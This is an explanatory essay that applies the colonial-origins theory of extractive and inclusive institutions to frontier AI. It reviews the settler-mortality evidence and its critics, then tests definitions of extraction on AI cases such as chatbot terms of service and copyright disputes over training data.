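# Extractive and inclusive institutions as a guide to who controls and benefits from frontier AI

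## The colonial-origins theory and the AI terms needed to apply it

In economics, institutions are the formal and informal rules that shape a society's economic incentives and distribute political power. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel memorial prize in economics for their work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. Their best-known argument is about former European colonies. In some, the colonisers set up extractive institutions, which moved resources, labour or rents (income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use) from most of the population to a narrow elite. In others, inclusive institutions developed, which gave a broad cross section of society secure property rights and economic opportunity. They argue that this difference explains much of why Canada is rich and the Congo is poor. A few companies now train the most capable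 AI systems, and the same distinction might help predict who will control and benefit from them.

*Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) defines institutions broadly. Economic institutions include property rights, contract law, market regulation and public education, while political institutions include the arrangements that determine who holds power and what limits it. How courts and officials interpret and enforce a law is part of the institution, so two countries with identical statutes can have quite different institutions. Organisations that act under the rules, such as a mining company or a ministry, are not themselves institutions, a distinction that matters a good deal when the organisation is an AI company.

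### From settler deaths to present incomes

The average income per person in the 12 richest countries is about 63 times that in the 11 poorest, by Acemoglu's figures. Rich countries also tend to have secure property rights and governments that obey the law. This correlation doesn't show that such institutions make countries rich, since a rich country can afford better courts. To test for causation, the three economists used the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops stationed in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. They needed a factor that had made institutions differ long ago but had no other effect on income today.

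*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) rests on three premises. First, European powers followed different policies in different colonies, and those policies created different institutions, ranging from those of "extractive states" to copies of the home country's. Second, how safely Europeans could settle in a colony influenced which policy they followed there. Third, the institutions outlasted independence. Together, these premises give a causal chain in which expected settler deaths influenced settlement, settlement influenced early institutions, and early institutions influenced present ones, which in turn affect present income.

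The link between deaths and settlement is the easiest to believe. In the first year of the Sierra Leone Company, 1792–93, 72 percent of the European settlers died. Malaria and yellow fever caused about four-fifths of European deaths in the tropics, and the British and French press reported the danger. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island up the Gambia River because too many of them would die there, and chose Australia instead. Local adults had far more immunity. British troops in Bengal and Madras died at a rate of 70 to 170 per thousand a year, while the rates for local troops serving beside them were 11 and 13. The theory relies on this contrast because it suggests that the diseases kept Europeans out without themselves making the local economy poor. Many Europeans still went to the Caribbean despite the mortality, because incomes there were very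 high.

Settlement shaped early institutions because settlers had to live under them. People who meant to farm or trade in a colony for life wanted courts, secure title to land and some say in government. They could also press for these things more effectively than the peoples they displaced, partly because they could leave for open land. Where few Europeans lived, the colonial power met little such pressure and built a state to keep control and ship out resources.

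In the theory's last step, institutions affect income through investment. People put money into a business, learn a trade or adopt a new technique when they expect to keep the proceeds rather than lose them to a ruler or a powerful neighbour.

The averages that Acemoglu and colleagues report follow the chain fairly well. In the quarter of their 64 former colonies with the lowest settler mortality, people of European descent made up 32 percent of the population in 1900, compared with 0.5 percent in the quarter with the highest. The low-mortality quarter averaged 7.9 on a 0-to-10 scale of protection against expropriation in 1985–95, and the high-mortality quarter averaged 5.9. Typical income per person in 1995 was more than five times as high in the low-mortality quarter. The evidence on early institutions is weaker than it looks, because Acemoglu and colleagues had no scores for government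 in 1900 in countries that were still colonies and gave them the lowest possible score. Part of the gap in early institutions therefore comes from an assumption. They also state that mortality is not the only or even the main cause of institutional differences. Their method requires only that mortality be one cause and that it affect present income in no other way. Critics have attacked both the mortality data and that second condition.

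### The Congo, Peru and Australia

King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo as a personal possession until the Belgian government took it over in 1908. Acemoglu and colleagues consider his rule probably the most extreme case of extraction. They cite historians who describe Africans being forced to grow cash crops, which were sold to the state at prices it controlled, and violence that broke up the region's economic and political life. Extraction continued under the Belgian government in a more orderly form. Jean-Philippe Peemans, an economic historian they also cite, calculated that taxes on Africans approached 60 percent of their income during the 1920s and 1930s.

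A high tax rate does not by itself make a state extractive. Some European governments today collect nearly half of national income, and their voters get schools, pensions and hospitals in return. Africans in the Congo had no vote on the tax, little protection for the property they had left after paying it, and no say in how the state spent it. Money usually flowed from colony to colonizer. In Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, Britain kept £2.4 million in taxes from the copper mines between 1930 and 1940 and sent back £136,000 in development grants.

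In Peru the Spanish crown took labour directly. The viceroy Francisco de Toledo set up a labour draft, the *mita*, in 1573, and it lasted until 1812. According to *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?* (Carpio and Guerrero 2021), more than 200 indigenous communities had to send one-seventh of their adult men each year, most of them to the silver mine at Potosí in present-day Bolivia, for between a third and a half of an ordinary labourer's wage. Colonial officials falsified their population counts, so Carpio and Guerrero looked for evidence of population loss in the surnames on Peru's 2011 electoral roll. Surnames pass from father to child, so a community permanently loses one when every man who has it leaves or dies childless. Near the boundary of the area subject to the draft, districts that had supplied workers have over a third fewer surnames than districts that had not.

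Researchers agree that the draft did harm while it ran, but they disagree about whether the damage is still visible in incomes. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, found household consumption about 25 percent lower today in the districts that had been subject to the draft. Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, followed 500 indigenous settlements and found that forced labour reduced local populations for about a century, but that they then recovered and there was no lasting local effect. This dispute matters because the 2001 theory depends on the persistence of such effects more than on any other premise.

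Australia might have gone a similar way. Most of its early settlers were ex-convicts, former jailers owned most of the land, and the law did not protect people from the arbitrary power of landowners. The settlers demanded jury trials, freedom from arbitrary arrest and elected representatives, arguing that, as Britons, they deserved the rights people had at home. The British government resisted at first, then conceded in stages. NSW Parliament's *First Elected Legislative Council, 1843*, records the country's first elections, which filled 24 of the 36 seats on the council of New South Wales. The governor could still block the council's bills. A committee chaired by the landowner William Charles Wentworth later proposed an upper house of hereditary peers, but the colony dropped the idea after one orator derided it as a "bunyip aristocracy". The constitution that gave New South Wales self-government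 became law in July 1855.

By 1843 convicts and former convicts were a small minority in the colony, and free immigrants did much to finish the campaign for rights. The common account, in which ex-convicts won their rights, is roughly right only for the early demands. Under the rules of 1842 only people who owned land or paid rent on property could vote. The Australian Electoral Commission's *First parliamentary election is held in NSW* notes that this left out most men, all women and all Indigenous people. The broad cross section that benefits from inclusive institutions is always drawn from the people whom the rules already recognise. Anyone who calls an arrangement for AI "inclusive" therefore has to say which population they mean: a company's customers, the citizens of its home country, or everybody.

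### Why the rules outlast the rulers

Acemoglu and colleagues offer three reasons why colonial rules often remain after the colonisers leave, even though a new government could in principle write new ones.

Good institutions, such as working courts and real limits on government, take money and political effort to build. If the colonial power has already built them, the leaders who take over have little to gain from dismantling them. Otherwise, those leaders may prefer to keep using the extractive institutions already in place rather than build new ones.

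The size of the elite also affects how likely extraction is to continue. Colonial powers often left a few local people to run an extractive state from day to day, and that small group tended to control the state after independence. When fewer people share the proceeds of extraction, each receives more and has a stronger motive to continue it.

Investments also give people a reason to support existing rules. Someone who has built a factory or trained for a profession under secure property rights has more reason to support public spending to enforce those rights than someone with little to lose. In a country with inclusive institutions, the number of people with such a stake can grow over time.

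Much of the evidence that colonial institutions persist comes from Latin America. Spain's monopolies and trade regulations survived there for most of the nineteenth century, after Spanish rule ended. Guatemala brought back forced labour to supply its coffee estates and kept it until 1945. In Africa, Mobutu Sese Seko revived forced labour in Zaire, the former Belgian Congo. Acemoglu has since allowed for a looser kind of persistence, in which the old rules disappear but still influence what replaces them. For example, Guatemala and Costa Rica had belonged to the same colonial kingdom, and both changed a great deal after independence. Guatemala ended up with much more repressive institutions than Costa Rica, partly because it began with different farm sizes and a larger Indigenous population.

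### Population density, and the wording of 2012

A year after the mortality paper, *Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) added population density as a second influence on the colonisers' choice. A dense population made extraction profitable because it supplied labour for mines and plantations, and often came with a working system of tax or tribute that Europeans could take over. Sparsely populated land offered little to extract and plenty of room to settle. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the award adds that colonisers also met less resistance there.

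The Spanish expedition that founded Buenos Aires in 1536 could not enslave enough people to grow its food, because few lived in the area. Hunger drove the expedition upriver to Asunción, where more people lived and the Spaniards enslaved them. Europeans colonised Argentina later, with more settlers and little forced labour.

*Reversal of Fortune* (2002) finds that, among former colonies, places that were relatively prosperous in 1500, such as the lands of the Aztecs, the Incas and the Mughals, are now relatively poor, while places that were poor then are now rich. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) disputes the measures of prosperity behind this finding. The comparison is between places rather than peoples. Much of the native population of North America and New Zealand did not survive colonisation, so the people who became rich there were mostly newcomers.

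The timing of the reversal is the part most relevant to new technology. The reversal came in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, long after the conquests, and coincided with industrialisation. To explain the delay, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a planter elite with secure rights of its own can run an agricultural economy tolerably well, because it owns the land and commands the labour. Industry needed investment and ideas from many people outside the elite, who had no reason to risk their money if the elite could seize the returns. The elite also had reason to fear that new industries would weaken its hold on power. On this view, extractive institutions do the most economic harm when a new technology requires broad participation. It is far from clear whether AI is such a technology.

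The popular version of the distinction comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012). Inclusive economic institutions "allow and encourage participation by the great mass of people in economic activities" that use their talents. They require secure private property, an unbiased legal system, public services that put people on a level footing, and freedom to start a business and choose a career. Extractive economic institutions have the opposite properties and serve "to extract incomes and wealth from one subset of society" for the benefit of another.

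Secure property for a few does not make economic institutions inclusive. In Barbados in 1680, some 39,000 of about 60,000 inhabitants were enslaved, and the 175 largest sugar planters owned most of them. The planters' property was safe, since 29 of the island's 40 judges and justices of the peace were large planters. Acemoglu and Robinson class Barbados as extractive for this reason. They also apply a political test. Inclusive economic institutions tend to go with power that is widely spread and constrained, but they also need a state strong enough to enforce the law. Somalia lacked such a state, so the dispersal of power among its clans did not produce inclusive institutions.

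### The AI terms, and a question about scale

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model can lose this label within months as more capable ones are released. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains frontier models.

Training produces a model. A computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data, or works through practice tasks, and repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Running it to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Compute is the hardware and running time that training and inference use. A developer pays for the compute to train a model before it has anything to sell, while the compute for inference grows with every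 user and task. A country or company can therefore have the weights of a good model but lack the chips to serve many people with it.

The colonial-origins theory is about countries, but Acemoglu draws a parallel between the onset of colonialism, the spread of industry and present decisions about AI, arguing that small differences can have large and lasting effects in periods of disruption. His parallel compares periods and does not imply that AI companies are colonial powers. Unlike the coloniser of the Congo, a frontier developer has competitors its customers can turn to, and it works under laws that governments make. But the three reasons for persistence are not specific to colonies. Sunk costs, small groups with large shares and investments that depend on existing rules are all easy to find in the AI industry. If the theory applies, it applies to the rules around the companies: property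 and contract law, controls on the sale of chips, the terms on which people may use a model, and the political process that can change any of these.

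## How well the colonial evidence holds up

Former colonies that protect property well are, on average, much richer than those that don't. Acemoglu and colleagues took their 0-to-10 scores for protection against expropriation from Political Risk Services, which rates countries for foreign investors. Across the 64 former colonies they studied, each extra point is associated with about 68 percent more income per person.

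That figure is weak evidence about causes. Wealth may pay for good courts, or some third factor, such as climate or culture, may improve both institutions and incomes. The people who compile the ratings also know which countries are rich, and may rate their institutions too generously. On the other hand, a single score is a crude measure of everything that courts, laws and limits on government do, which makes a real effect look smaller than it is.

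### A substitute for a lottery

The cleanest test would assign good and bad institutions to countries at random. Economists can't do that, so they look for an instrumental variable, something that pushed countries towards better or worse institutions for reasons unconnected with whatever else makes them rich or poor. Acemoglu and colleagues used settler mortality, which, if their theory is right, sorted the colonies somewhat as random assignment would.

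The calculation has two stages. The first predicts each country's protection score from its settler mortality alone, which accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the scores. The second compares income with these predicted scores instead of the actual ones, so it ignores differences in institutions unrelated to settler mortality.

With one instrument, this amounts to a division. A colony with ten times the settler mortality of another scores about 1.4 points lower on institutions today and has about 73 percent less income. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the 1.4 points must account for all of the 73 percent, so each point must multiply income by about 2.6.

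The method depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that settler mortality affects income today only through institutions. Suppose malaria, which killed many settlers, also makes workers in the same places less productive now. The estimated effect of institutions would then include damage done by malaria. No test can prove the restriction, but some can provide evidence against it. When Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for the present extent of malaria, the estimated effect of institutions fell by about a quarter but remained clearly above zero. They also replaced settler mortality with a record of where yellow fever had once struck. Yellow fever is mostly gone and can hardly lower incomes today, yet the result was almost the same. Further tests, which used early institutions and European settlement as extra instruments, gave no sign that mortality had a separate effect on income.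 Acemoglu and colleagues warn that such tests can miss a fault that all the instruments share.

### From Nigeria to Chile

Economists usually report these effects as coefficients on the logarithm of income. The plain regression gives 0.52, which means that each point multiplies income by e^0.52, or 1.68. The two-stage coefficient is 0.94. To show what the difference amounts to, Acemoglu and colleagues compare Nigeria, which scores about 5.6, with Chile, which scores about 7.8. The gap is 2.2 points:

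- plain regression: 2.2 × 0.52 = 1.14, and e^1.14 is about 3.1
- two-stage estimate: 2.2 × 0.94 = 2.07, and e^2.07 is about 7.9

By the second estimate, giving Nigeria Chile's institutions would raise its income nearly eightfold in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a sevenfold increase because they count only the income added. They treat it as an upper bound, since part of the gap between the two countries' scores may be error. Chile's actual income was about 12.5 times Nigeria's.

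The size of the effect depends heavily on which countries are in the sample and on what else the calculation allows for.

| Two-stage estimate | Coefficient | Effect of a 2.2-point gap on income |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 former colonies | 0.94 | × 7.9 |
| Without the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 1.28 | × 16.7 |
| Without Africa | 0.58 | × 3.6 |
| Allowing for malaria in 1994 | 0.69 | × 4.6 |

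The two-stage estimate is barely larger than the plain one when African countries are excluded. Among African countries alone, the link between mortality and protection scores is considerably weaker, and the effect on income is no longer statistically significant.

Removing the influence of wealth on institutions nearly doubled the main estimate, which is odd because the estimate should shrink if wealth pays for good institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the increase to crude measurement, which had made the unadjusted estimate too low. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk*, thinks the method obscures a choice between two awkward conclusions. Either prosperity makes governance much worse, which contradicts what political scientists and historians have found, or settler deaths centuries ago are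 a better measure of what matters in modern institutions than the judgement of experts who can observe them. The blogger Maia Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, takes the increase as a sign that mortality also reflects other influences on income, including geography.

Acemoglu and colleagues checked their explanation by using a second present-day measure, the limits on a country's executive, to correct for noise in the first. They got an estimate of 0.87, so crude measurement could produce a gap of this size. But they acknowledge that the check can't rule out a third factor that improves both measures along with income.

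In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu repeated the exercise with newer data, replacing the expropriation scores with the World Bank's rule-of-law index for 2019–22. When log mortality is one unit higher, log income is 0.61 lower and the index is 0.41 lower. Dividing 0.61 by 0.41 gives a coefficient of about 1.5. It can't be compared directly with the 0.94 from 2001 because the new index uses a different scale, from roughly −2 to 2.

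The fitted line has an R-squared of 0.51, and Acemoglu writes that institutional differences may account for as much as 51 percent of the variation in prosperity. R-squared measures how closely the countries lie to the line, and he warns in a footnote that this value does not mean that history caused 51 percent of the variation. He attributes 41 percent of the variation in present institutions to colonial history, based on the first stage. The new estimate shows that the pattern has lasted another quarter of a century, but it uses the same mortality data as the 2001 study, so it can't be used to answer objections to those data.

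### The dispute over the death rates

In *An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data* (2008), the economist David Albouy traced the 64 death rates back to their sources. Only 28 came from within the country they were used for. Acemoglu and colleagues had taken the other 36 from places they thought had similar diseases.

Some of these assignments look very weak. Three death rates from French campaigns in western Mali are used for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda. Mali's own rate, 2,940 per thousand a year, comes from a yellow fever epidemic in 1878 that killed 49 percent of an expedition in two months. Multiplying by six to get an annual figure assumes that the epidemic continued all year among fresh troops. The rates for sixteen Latin American countries come from the deaths of 19 bishops. Bishops lived more comfortably than soldiers, so Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied the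 bishops' death rates by 4.25, the ratio of the death rate for French soldiers campaigning in Mexico to the rate for bishops in the coolest region. Albouy points out that the Mexican figure of 71 per thousand was not an annual rate, and that the soldiers spent more time in hot Veracruz than in cooler Mexico City. He divides an annual rate of 61 per thousand by the rate for bishops in the hottest region and gets a ratio of 1.86.

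He also objects that the rates mix different populations. Some are for soldiers in barracks and others for soldiers on campaign, who had worse water, food and shelter. A few are the highest recorded rates for African labourers whom colonial powers had forced to move. Campaign rates appear more often for countries that are poor and have insecure property rights today, which helps build the expected pattern into the data. Malta, for example, has a rate of 16.3, while Algeria has one of 78.2 from the years of the French conquest. Within about a decade, Algeria's rate had fallen close to that of the Mediterranean islands.

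When Albouy dropped the 36 assigned rates and corrected Mali's, the link between mortality and institutions lost statistical significance once he controlled for geography or other factors. When he also controlled for campaigns and forced labour, the link almost disappeared. This makes the two-stage method unreliable, because it divides by the strength of that link, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any answer. Some of his estimates reach 2, which would imply that Mexico would be over 40 times as rich as the United States if it had the same property rights.

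Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011) replied to Albouy in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*. They agreed that the highest mortality rates were too high and capped every rate at 250 per thousand, which A. M. Tulloch, a nineteenth-century authority, had estimated as the average for European soldiers in West Africa. A rate of 250 was enough to deter almost any settler. With the cap, the link between mortality and institutions became stronger, and most of Albouy's other changes no longer mattered much.

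They also defended the assigned rates with evidence from outside the original data. Victorian life insurers charged extra premiums for service abroad, and the premiums for South America imply death rates that give similar results. They argued that soldiers on campaign did much the same things as at other times, and that Albouy had labelled campaigns inconsistently. He classed New Zealand as peaceful, although more British soldiers died there from battle and accidents than from disease.

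Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. Albouy had already objected to the cap, arguing that it removes differences within Africa that count against the theory. Hong Kong's rate of 14.9 came from troops who campaigned near Beijing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an 1847 article by Tulloch to support it, but Albouy takes from the same article a rate of 285 for British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong itself. But discarding more than half the countries is a drastic response to rough data. Among the 28 that remain, the finding depends heavily on Gambia, which has a surprisingly good score for a country that had coups in 1981 and 1994. Without Gambia, most of the original result returns, and a finding that depends on one small country can't settle the argument for either side.

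Even on the original data, the uncertainty is large. Acemoglu and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.72 for their main estimate. Given the gap in institutions between Nigeria and Chile, that range implies that Chile's income would be anywhere from about 4 to about 44 times Nigeria's.

### What else the settlers brought

Even if the death rates were accurate, settlers could have affected incomes through more than the rules they brought. Edward Glaeser and three co-authors argued in 2004 that settlers also brought their education, and that this may be what made their colonies rich. If so, low mortality leads to high income today through something other than property rights, and the exclusion restriction fails. Albouy makes a similar point about Canada, New Zealand and the United States, where Europeans "imported their entire civilization".

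The 2001 paper contains a partial answer. Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for the share of each population that was of European descent in 1975. The coefficient on institutions hardly changed, at 0.96, and the share had no significant effect. So the presence of Europeans doesn't seem to explain the wealth of the settler colonies. But descent is a poor measure of education, because schools can teach people of any ancestry.

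Adding years of schooling to the calculation would not be a reliable test either, because schooling itself improves as countries get richer. Acemoglu and colleagues point out, in connection with malaria and health, that including a factor of this kind understates the effect of institutions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an economic institution. Acemoglu includes public education, so a school system that settlers founded would support his theory, while the skills they arrived with would not. This broad definition makes the theory easier to defend, but the estimate then cannot separate the effect of a land registry from that of a primary school.

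The comparison with a lottery also fails because a fair trial requires that one country's treatment not affect the others. Mindel, drawing on the blogger Joe Francis, notes that colonies in the Americas took enslaved people from Africa, so the institutions of one continent damaged societies on another. The low incomes of some African countries may partly reflect what happened in places that the calculation treats as separate cases.

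### The dispute of August 2026

On 17 August 2026 *The Economist* published an article that called Acemoglu the world's most influential economist and "oddly unconvincing". By Mindel's account, it criticised his work on institutions for poor data and imprecise theory. It largely repeated Albouy's criticisms of the data and added that the Nobel committee had called the mortality figures "sometimes sketchy". Acemoglu defended his work by saying that Albouy had dropped half the sample, including the United States, Canada and Australia. This is only partly right, because Albouy's sample of 28 excludes Australia but includes the United States and Canada. Albouy does argue, however, that none of the three belongs in the test.

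Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'* summarises the complaints about theory. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama pointed to China, which grew fast without inclusive institutions. The answer in *Why Nations Fail* is that extractive institutions can produce growth for a time but not sustain it. But without a limit on how long such growth can last, it is hard to say what would prove the book wrong.

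The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2011 that the theory runs in an infinite loop. In Acemoglu's account, political power does shape economic rules, the rules distribute wealth, and wealth shapes political power. Such a loop can exist, but it can't explain why one country entered a good loop and another a bad one. Settler mortality was meant to be the outside cause that set countries on different paths, so doubts about the death rates weaken the theory as well as the estimate.

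Acemoglu called *The Economist*'s article a "hit piece", and the magazine printed his reply. Yıldız (2026), in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*, quotes him accusing the magazine of being unconvincing, the same charge it had made against him. The economics blogger Noah Smith says prominent economists condemned the article. Maliranta (2026), in *Acemoglulla on asiaa*, an editorial in a Finnish economics journal, notes that the article's harshest claims were anonymous.

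Much of the defence concerned Acemoglu's standing. Smith doesn't think the article discredits him, but considers most of its criticisms justified and the empirical basis of *Why Nations Fail* "fairly shaky". He adds that most leading economists have produced work with similar faults. Mindel sides with Acemoglu overall, but she accepts the criticism of the data and had made it herself several times.

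### What an exact estimate would leave open

Albouy concludes that the theory lacks a strong empirical foundation, not that it is false. He agrees that West Africa and the Caribbean were deadly for Europeans. The histories of forced labour in the Congo and of the settlers' campaign in New South Wales do not depend on the disputed death rates, and secure property clearly correlates with income in every version of the data. It is still reasonable to think that colonial institutions affected later prosperity, but the size of the effect is unknown and the sevenfold figure deserves little weight.

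Even if 0.94 were exactly right, it would describe how the average incomes of former colonies came to differ over centuries. Average income doesn't change when money moves from many people to a few, so it can't show who within a country gains from a new technology. The United States scores 10, the maximum, on the expropriation index. That score would be the same whether the income from AI went to a few shareholders or to most of the population, because the index measures only how safe investors are from the government.

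The colonial estimate also would not identify which rules matter. Acemoglu and colleagues write that they treat institutions largely as a "black box", and that their results do not point to concrete steps that would improve them. For AI, the main question is whether a change in chip controls, contract terms or competition law would alter who can use a frontier model within the next few years, and the colonial regressions contain no information about that. The theory can still direct attention to who makes the rules and from whom they take, but the evidence has to come from AI itself.

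## What counts as extractive, tested on AI cases

Writers who apply the colonial distinction to AI often call AI companies extractive. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025), for example, says that generative AI firms "often operate as extractive institutions". But the original theory treats companies as organisations, not institutions. In *Institutional Change*, the economic historian Douglass North compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations, including firms, to the players.

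In his example, where piracy pays best, organisations will invest in becoming better pirates. Removing one crew changes little if the next crew faces the same rewards. Replacing the managers of an AI company would also change little if the law still rewarded the same conduct. Criticism of a company is therefore more useful when critics name the rule that makes the conduct profitable.

The line between institutions and organisations isn't perfectly clear, because organisations make rules too. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, argues that an organisation's internal rules make it a special kind of institution. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, describes firms, like nations, as economies of rules, and quotes Acemoglu's remark that some firms follow fairly inclusive principles while others are closer to extractive institutions. One of Harré's cases is an Amazon scheduling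 program that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. Company policy allowed this, and the workers had no say in the program's design.

AI developers also make rules for outsiders. In their terms of service, they decide what happens to users' conversations, and several forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. We can judge each rule by whom it takes from and whether those people can refuse it. The question of whether a whole company is extractive is too vague to test, because the same company can give users a good deal under one rule and take something from authors under another.

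### A definition, and a $25 subscription

A workable definition is that a rule is extractive if it takes labour, property or income from many people to benefit a few, and the people who lose cannot refuse or change the rule.

"Taking" only makes sense against a baseline, and a reasonable one is how people would fare if the other side had no dealings with them. Congolese farmers who had to sell their crops to Leopold's state at prices it set would have been better off left alone, but people who overpay for useful software would not be better off if the seller vanished. Refusal has to be a practical option, since a legal right to leave does little for someone with nowhere to go. The condition about changing the rule excludes ordinary taxes in a democracy, which nobody can refuse but voters can change.

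Definitions of extractive institutions differ on how many people must lose. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu describes these institutions as taking from "the population", whereas in their 2012 book, Acemoglu and Robinson require only that one subset of society gain at another's expense. Under the 2012 definition, a rule can be extractive towards small minorities such as authors and data annotators even if their country's institutions are mostly inclusive.

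Suppose an AI service costs $10 a month to provide, including an ordinary return for investors, and its only seller charges $25. Some customers value it at $40 a month and others at $20.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | There are few producers | One seller |
| Monopoly rent | Weak competition lets a seller earn more than it needs to stay in business | $15 per customer per month |
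| Exclusion | People miss a benefit but lose nothing they had | Those who value the service at $20 go without |
| Extraction | A rule takes from people who can't refuse or change it | None so far |

The last row is empty because each customer who buys still gains $15 a month. It would have an entry if the law made everyone subscribe, because someone who values the service at $5 would lose $20 a month. It would also have one if the law kept out a rival ready to sell the same service for $12. Customers would then pay $13 a month more than they need to, under a rule they can't escape, and the monopoly rent would become extraction, as it did under Spain's colonial trade monopolies.

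A rule that keeps most people away from a new technology is neither inclusive nor extractive, because it denies them an opportunity but takes nothing from them. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory has no category for such a rule, since it treats inclusive and extractive institutions as opposites, as if every institution were one or the other. Harré's table of AI institutions doesn't separate exclusion from extraction. It lists closed proprietary systems, technical gatekeeping, concentrated gains and data extraction as marks of extractive institutions, but only data extraction clearly involves taking something from people.

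### Secure property in Barbados

The large planters who controlled the courts of seventeenth-century Barbados also held all eight of its most senior military posts. A planter who sold enslaved people to another could count on a court to enforce the sale. Secure property rights usually protect people from having things taken from them. In Barbados the property included people, who had no right even to their own labour, so the planters' secure rights made the taking possible. Courts that enforced those rights more effectively would have made things worse for the enslaved, and markets didn't help them because they were among the goods for sale.

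In *Root Causes*, a 2003 IMF article, Acemoglu writes that good institutions also limit what elites and other powerful groups can do to everyone else. The Caribbean slave plantations had no such limits. The expropriation index in the 2001 paper would probably have missed their absence, because the planters largely were the government and investors in sugar had little to fear from them.

Acemoglu and colleagues knew that the index was narrow, but argued that foreign and domestic investors face similar risks, and that expropriation risk goes along with a wider "cluster of institutions", including independent courts, civil liberties and equal access to education. That was a reasonable assumption for comparing whole countries in the 1980s, when a government that seized factories often treated its citizens badly too, but it may not hold for AI.

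A country could leave data centres and model weights in private hands, but let its AI companies use anyone's work without payment and refuse to license new developers. Investors in the existing companies would be safe, so by the standard of the 2001 paper the country would look inclusive and could score as well as one that protected everybody. The World Bank's rule-of-law index, which Acemoglu used in his Nobel lecture, is broader and draws on measures of civil liberties and competitiveness, so it might capture some of the difference. But countries also score higher on it for enforcing contracts well, even if the contracts are one-sided.

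*Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* warns more generally that treating secure property as an institution comes close to defining institutions by their outcomes. Insecure property can result from different rules, such as barriers to entry or a government's power to confiscate. A single score does not show which rule is responsible, so the AI cases below have to be judged one rule at a time.

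### A free chatbot whose provider sets the terms

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without paying, and this arrangement is not extractive. The provider writes the terms, can change them later, and may train future models on the conversations unless the user objects. Users have no vote on any of this, but they can leave easily, several rivals offer much the same thing, and most users would be worse off if the service disappeared. They give up some privacy, but they keep their conversations even when the company has a copy.

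This verdict depends on users being able to leave easily. If a school or a benefits office dealt with people only through one company's chatbot, those people couldn't refuse the company's terms, and a clause that charged them a fee or took their data would be extractive. Users could also gradually become unable to leave if they kept years of work and correspondence in one assistant and had no way to move it. The company could then raise its price. European data protection law already gives people a right to take personal data to another provider, and this kind of right probably protects users better than a say in how the company drafts its terms.

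### Training on published work

Developers train models on books, articles and pictures, mostly without permission from the owners or payment to them. In the United States the main rule at issue is fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) found that whether fair use covers AI training was still unsettled in early November 2026.

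Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, though he thought that training without permission would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that both rulings depended on the facts before the court and leave later cases open.

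Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, to settle the claims about pirated copies. The settlement won approval in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*).

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first ruling from an appeals court came on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had used material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build an AI search tool for lawyers. The court upheld the finding that Ross had infringed copyright. It stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so Mills probably reads the decision too broadly in taking it to rule out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging.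 Madigan (2026), writing for a copyright holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, still expects the reasoning to extend to generative models. Mills also reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it had circumvented technical protections.

Anthropic took from copyright owners when it used pirated books, but copyright law forbade this and the company paid a settlement. The law protected the owners, though unevenly. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, some of them duplicates, but the settlement covered only books whose owners had registered them in time with the US Copyright Office, so many other authors got nothing.

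Under a firm ruling that developers may train on any lawfully obtained work without paying, authors could keep their work out of training only by not publishing it. Whether the ruling would take anything from them is less clear, because they could still sell their books. They would receive no licence fee, but the courts are still deciding whether they have a right to one. Lost sales are better evidence that the ruling takes something from them. An illustrator whose clients now generate pictures in her style loses income to a product made partly from her own work, whereas the author of a specialised history of Malta may lose nothing. The ruling would be extractive towards people whose work the models can replace, and probably not towards the rest.

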